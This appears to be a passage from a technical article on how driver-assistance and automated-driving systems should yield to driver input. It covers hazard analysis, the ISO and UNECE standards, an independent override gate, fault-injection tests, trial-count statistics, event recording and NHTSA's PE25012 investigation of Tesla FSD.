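| Stopped too soon | The driver steers round a truck and relaxes, and lane centring pulls the car back towards it | After a firm swerve, stay on the driver's new path until the driver confirms a return |

The last step is to identify what could cause each fault, which can reveal conflicts between requirements. For example, if a driver in thick gloves swerves round a truck and the sensor in the steering wheel rim doesn't detect the hand, the second requirement makes the car resume lane centring half a second later, steering straight towards the truck. Engineers could fix this by treating sustained torque on the wheel as evidence of a hand.

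STPA also treats overconfidence as an error in a controller's process model, which is its picture of what it controls. If the planner is too confident that a lane is empty, its process model is wrong. This is why the first requirement applies regardless of the planner's confidence. But STPA doesn't produce probabilities, so it can't show which of the five faults deserves the most effort, and analysts can still overlook a scenario.

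### What the standards add

ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for road vehicles, covers hazards caused by faults, such as a torque sensor stuck at zero. Engineers rate each hazard for severity, exposure (how often the car is in the relevant situation) and controllability (how many drivers could avoid the harm). The ratings determine how rigorous development must be, on a scale from A to D.

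Under ISO 26262, steering that works against the driver on a motorway would get the highest ratings for severity and exposure. If fewer than 90% of drivers could cope, the hazard is rated level D. If at least 99% could, it drops to level B, and the target for random hardware failures loosens from one failure per 100 million hours to one per 10 million. An optimistic view of drivers therefore lowers the standard the car has to meet. The standard assumes that the driver is fit to drive and obeys the law, which isn't true of a driver looking at a phone.

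A detector can assign 99% confidence to an empty lane and be wrong even though nothing has malfunctioned. ISO 21448 covers such performance limits and reasonably foreseeable misuse. Overconfidence in fog is a performance limit, and a driver who stops watching the road is foreseeable misuse. Engineers look for triggering conditions, such as low sun, and try to turn unknown hazardous scenarios into known ones that they can fix. They may still take the driver's likely reaction into account, but they have to consider that it may come late or not at all.

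UL 4600, whose principal author was Koopman, is for vehicles that drive without human supervision, so a safety case under it can't rely on an attentive driver to intervene. Among other things, the manufacturer has to argue that perception and machine learning are safe enough, and track whether its assumptions hold on the road. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers machine learning in road vehicles, from training data to monitoring after release. It comes closest to treating confidence as a safety property, because developers have to manage uncertainty in a model's output. None of these standards sets a maximum calibration error.

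In the introduction to Regulation 171, which covers Level 2 systems, UNECE accepts that a system may not fully comply with traffic rules everywhere, and says the driver's continued involvement "is deemed to compensate for this". It also warns that the better a system is, the less closely drivers are likely to supervise it, and concedes that driver monitoring can't directly assess whether the driver's mind is on the road. A manufacturer that relies on this supervision should therefore test drivers who have used the system for weeks, since newcomers will probably watch the road more closely.

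### An override path outside the planner

Carey argues that shutdown should depend on a small, separately verified module. In a car, the planner's commands could pass through a simple controller that reads the torque sensor, the pedals and the off switch directly, and blocks those commands when the driver overrides the system. The controller would have no access to maps, detected objects or confidence scores, so the override would work even if the planner's confidence score for an empty lane were high. With conventional hydraulic brakes, the pedal also acts on the brakes independently of the driving software.

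Regulation 157 complicates this by requiring the steering threshold to vary with the driver's attentiveness, which makes the threshold depend on the monitoring camera. A designer can limit the effect of a camera error by letting the camera raise the threshold only to a fixed maximum. If the camera's signal is missing or more than half a second old, the threshold returns to its lower value.

Two gates are safer than one, but failures with a shared cause limit the benefit. If each gate fails to release control once in 1,000 attempts, and the failures are independent, both fail once in a million. If 5% of failures have a shared cause, such as the loss of a common power supply, both fail about once in 20,000. Giving the gates separate power supplies and sensors would then reduce the risk more than adding a third gate of the same kind.

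An independent gate also reduces the testing needed over the life of the car. A manufacturer may update its planner every month, and each update puts earlier test results for the planner in doubt. If the gate and its inputs stay the same, most of the evidence about releasing control remains valid.

### Monitoring disagreement and injecting faults

A separate monitor can compare the driver's input with perception's output. It might react whenever the driver brakes hard or swerves while the software's estimated chance of a hazard is below 1%. It would then block the automation's acceleration for five seconds, send the disagreement to perception as evidence, and save a recording. At the rates in the earlier Bayesian example, about 71% of these reactions to hard braking would be false alarms. That is tolerable because each one only keeps the car below its set speed for a few seconds. The monitor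 should be able to restrain the automation but never the driver.

Engineers can test the gate and the monitor by fault injection, which means causing errors on purpose:

- hold the torque sensor at zero, then turn the wheel
- delay the brake pedal's signal to the driving software by 300 milliseconds
- report an attentive driver as inattentive, then swerve
- delete a truck from the perception output, leave the confidence in a clear lane at 99%, then brake

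The first two are faults that ISO 26262 covers. The other two fall under ISO 21448 because they imitate wrong outputs from components that are working normally. Deleting the truck is particularly useful because engineers could wait a long time to observe a real car making that mistake.

A test also needs a time limit. ISO 26262 defines the fault-tolerant time interval as the time between a fault and the hazardous event it could cause. For instance, a faulty steering motor might accelerate a car sideways at 1 m/s². A 1.9-metre-wide car in the middle of a 3.6-metre lane would then reach the lane marking in 1.3 seconds. If the driver needs one second to react, the software has 0.3 seconds to detect the fault and switch off the motor, and even then the car may cross the line before the driver can straighten it.

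### A test matrix

Tests of driver input should separately vary the input, the software's confidence, and what is really on the road. In the matrix below, a Level 2 car is travelling at 110 km/h on a motorway, and engineers set the software's confidence by altering the perception output. The limits are again invented, and the last two rows apply only to cars that accept spoken warnings.

| Input | Confidence that the lane is clear | Pass if a stopped truck is ahead | Pass if the lane is clear |
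|---|---|---|---|
| Hard braking | 99% | Brakes as hard as the driver asks; does not speed up again towards the truck | Brakes as hard as the driver asks; assistance available again within 10 s |
| Hard braking | 50% | As above, and keeps braking if the driver eases off | As above, once the sensors confirm a clear lane |
| Firm steering | 99% | Releases within 0.2 s; does not steer back towards the truck | Releases within 0.2 s; centring returns when the driver confirms |
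| Firm steering | 50% | As above, and slows | As above, and slows by no more than 20 km/h |
| Accelerator | 99% | Speeds up; emergency braking stays available | Speeds up within 0.3 s |
| Accelerator | 50% | Warns the driver; emergency braking yields only to a new press by a driver watching the road | Warns the driver; speeds up on a new press |
| Knee against the wheel | 99% | Stays in its lane; emergency braking stays available | Stays in its lane |
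| Knee against the wheel | 50% | Stays in its lane and slows | Stays in its lane and slows by no more than 20 km/h |
| "Truck ahead!" | 99% | Starts to slow within 1 s | Starts to slow within 1 s; back to speed within 10 s |
| "Truck ahead!" | 50% | Brakes within 1 s | Brakes within 1 s; back to speed once the sensors confirm a clear lane |

In the 99% rows, the software starts with the same estimate whether or not the truck is there, so its first response to a given input must be the same in both columns. No software could meet a criterion that required different first responses. The outcomes can differ only later, as the car gets more evidence. The last column is needed because, without it, a car that made an emergency stop at every touch of the controls would do well.

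If the driver accelerates towards a truck and the software gives a 99% probability that no truck is there, the car will probably hit it. No rule about driver input can prevent that, because the driver's input is consistent with the software's estimate. Engineers have to improve the software's perception instead.

Some criteria can also be enforced more strictly than others. UNECE divides the requirements for Level 2 systems into three groups. A system must meet those in the first group in every relevant test. Releasing the steering within 0.2 seconds belongs in this group. Outside circumstances may sometimes prevent a system from meeting those in the second. Slowing by no more than 20 km/h might fit here, since a car behind or a steep hill could affect the result. Requirements in the third group are hard to test directly, so assessors examine the design instead.

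Tests with people also need to measure whether the system judged the driver correctly. Feng recommends counting failures of control that occur after the system confidently but wrongly estimates that the driver is ready. Average accuracy can hide these failures. If a monitor is right about 98% of drivers, the other 2% may be mostly people who are looking at the road but thinking about something else. Feng also wants tests to include drivers who don't answer, misunderstand the system or take over too soon. A prediction of readiness that works with one set of prompts may not work with another, so a manufacturer that rewrites its alerts should test them on people again.

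### How many trials are enough

Passing a few hundred tests says little about rare failures. If a system fails with probability $p$ on each trial, the chance of no failures in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean result, at 95% confidence, is the $p$ that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

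The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. To claim a failure rate below one in 10,000, a manufacturer therefore needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the manufacturer needs about 47,000 trials in total, and if two fail, about 63,000.

A system must fail much less often than claimed to have a good chance of passing. One that fails on average once in 30,000 trials has only a 37% chance of completing all 30,000 without a failure, compared with 97% for one that fails once in a million.

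Whether a failure rate of one in 10,000 is good enough depends on the size of the fleet. If a million cars each need one urgent override a year, that rate means 100 failed overrides a year.

On a test rig where a motor turns the wheel and a computer simulates the road, 30,000 trials of 20 seconds each take about a week. Dividing them evenly among the 20 combinations in the matrix gives 1,500 trials for each. That is only enough to claim a failure rate below one in 500 for each combination. Supporting the original claim for every combination takes 600,000 trials, or about two weeks on ten rigs.

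The trials also have to vary as real inputs do, because a motor that makes the same push 30,000 times mostly tests that one push. Engineers should draw the force, duration, speed and road layout at random from recorded driving. They also have to show that the rig behaves like a car, for instance by repeating a few hundred trials on a track and comparing release times. Regulation 171 has an annex on judging whether such virtual tools are credible.

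Repeated trials with the same person aren't independent either. If 100 people each do 300 trials, and the correlation between one person's results is 0.05, the 30,000 trials provide about as much information as 1,900 independent ones. The bound then rises from one in 10,000 to about one in 600.

The number of drivers tested limits what a manufacturer can claim about drivers in general. According to guidance in ISO 26262, a test with 20 valid results, all successful, shows that about 85% of drivers could control the situation. This is below the 90% required for the standard's middle class of controllability. By the same calculation, showing 90% would take about 30 drivers without a failure, and showing 99% would take about 300.

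The safety case should separate the claim that drivers will act in time from the claim that the car will follow their input when they do. If 90% of drivers act in time and the car follows 99.99% of their inputs, the chance of a successful intervention is just under 90%. Making the car ten times less likely to fail to follow an input would add less than 0.01 percentage points, while better alerts or slowing down earlier could add several.

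### Recording who was in control

A safety case also needs a way to find out when its claims are wrong. Digital Trends reported that a Tesla drove through a motorway closure in Fairfield, California, on the night of 13 October 2026 and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly told investigators that he was asleep with Full Self-Driving engaged. Investigators haven't independently confirmed that the system was active, but they could use the car's data logs to find out what it was doing.

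To settle such questions, a recorder would need to store the driver's steering torque and pedal positions, the planner's commands, and the commands that the steering motor and brakes carried out. It would also need to store the software's confidence, its rating of the driver's attention, and every alert. Twenty such signals, sampled 50 times a second at four bytes each, take up only 240 kilobytes a minute, less than many photographs. Video takes up far more, but limited memory is a poor reason to keep only two seconds of the other signals. All the modules need a common clock, because an error of half a second could make it look as though the driver took over before the system disengaged, or the reverse.

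Rules about which crashes count can also leave gaps. UNECE defines a safety-critical occurrence as a collision that happens while the system is in "on" mode and either causes an injury needing medical help or sets off an airbag or similar device. "On" includes stand-by, so a crash during a brief override still counts. As the 2024 text is worded, a crash two seconds after the driver presses the off switch doesn't count, even if the system had steered the car into danger.

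### PE25012 and warnings to the driver

NHTSA is investigating whether drivers can supervise a Level 2 system in practice. The agency opened PE25012, a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), on 7 October 2025. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) covers about 2.9 million cars and lists 58 reported incidents, involving 14 crashes and 23 injuries but no deaths.

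Two kinds of incident are most common. In one, a car with FSD engaged runs a red light at a junction, and in some cases it appears to have stopped completely first. Six of the reports that manufacturers must file describe such crashes, four of them with injuries. Several incidents happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, where NHTSA understands that Tesla has since acted. In the other, the car moves into a lane for oncoming traffic, sometimes apparently giving the driver little notice or chance to intervene. Much of the evidence comes from complaints that NHTSA has yet to verify, some of which allege that FSD gave no warning of what it was about to do.

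The agency says it will focus on whether unexpected manoeuvres "forestall the driver's supervision". For example, if a car stopped at a red light pulls away at 1.5 m/s² and the crossing traffic is 6 metres beyond the stop line, an attentive driver has about 2.6 seconds from the first movement to notice it, decide that it is a mistake and brake hard. A signal one second before the car moved would increase that to 3.6 seconds, because without it even a driver who is watching the light has no reason to act until the car is moving.

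By December, the agency had 62 complaints, 14 manufacturer reports and four media reports. In a letter to Tesla, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), it asks for details of each incident:

- whether the driver got an alert, how long before the alleged violation, and at what speed
- whether the car issued a "Take Over Immediately" request, and when
- for alleged crashes, whether an attentive driver could have intervened adequately, including when the system gave no proper warning

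NHTSA's question about attentive drivers is essentially the controllability question in ISO 26262, but the agency is asking it after the cars have gone on sale. It also wants to know how soon each alert reaches the driver after the system detects a problem, and whether Tesla has studied how drivers respond.

For each alleged crash, NHTSA requests a timeline that starts 30 seconds before the first violation. It should cover what the system perceived, what it planned to do, what it showed the driver, how it rated the driver's attention, whether it detected hands on the wheel, and when the driver steered, braked or accelerated. Investigators could use the timeline to distinguish drivers who got no warning from drivers who ignored one. They could also find cases in which what the car displayed didn't match what it planned, such as a car that showed a red light and drove on. In the letter, NHTSA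 doesn't ask how confident the software was about each traffic light, so the timelines alone may not show whether the software was overconfident.

Tesla needed more time to answer than the original deadline of 19 January 2026 allowed. It explained that keyword searches had returned many unrelated items and that 8,313 records still needed manual review, according to an extension memo that month (NHTSA, 2026). A later memo, NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026), gave Tesla until 13 April to answer questions about its test results and design changes, and limited those answers to FSD (Supervised). Neither memo contains a finding on whether the cars have a defect.

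### The UN regulation on automated driving systems

The United Nations has moved towards having manufacturers make the safety argument for automated driving systems before sale. On 24 June 2026, its vehicle standards forum adopted a regulation for governments that approve vehicles before sale and a parallel text, Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (Bennett Jones, *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). The first is UN Regulation 185, which applies to cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

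News reports differ on when the rules take effect. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gives roughly one month after adoption, while The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027. January is more plausible for Regulation 185, because governments have at least six months to object under the agreement behind such regulations. If so, it would not yet be in force in October 2026. The global version has to go through national rule-making, and Bennett Jones expects Canada to update its standards in the coming years.

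The new rules rely more on safety management, safety cases and monitoring after sale than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). Authorities will also require a data recorder in each vehicle, credible test tools (including virtual ones) and audits of the manufacturer's safety management, according to WAM.

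Regulation 157 specifies which driver inputs must end automated lane keeping, while the approach in Regulation 185 leaves the manufacturer to prove more about its response to driver input. The latter approach suits new designs, including cars without a steering wheel, but two companies could defend quite different overrides, and outsiders may not see either company's argument. A guidance document is meant to make authorities interpret the rules consistently. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) shows that the drafters planned to submit a refined version in September 2026.

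GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises a late amendment to the draft, made in May 2026, under which the conditions for user intervention include gaze directed to the area relevant to the driving task. This is easy to test with a camera, but gaze alone is weak evidence that someone is ready to drive. A manufacturer that used it to decide when to hand over control would need separate evidence that people who meet the condition can drive safely in the next few seconds.

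Another May proposal, for the global version, sets the recording period for visual images at 7 seconds before and after an event, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The working party adopted a revised version. Seven seconds would cover most last-moment takeovers, but in some of the frontal Autopilot crashes the hazard was visible at least 10 seconds before impact, so the images would start after the driver's first chance to act.

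Regulation 185 doesn't apply to driver assistance, so it wouldn't cover the cars in PE25012. In countries that apply the UN rules, Regulation 171 covers Level 2 systems and combines an audit, physical tests and monitoring by the manufacturer. In the United States, a manufacturer can sell a Level 2 system without a regulator first approving its safety case, so NHTSA has to ask for much of the same evidence after drivers have reported problems.
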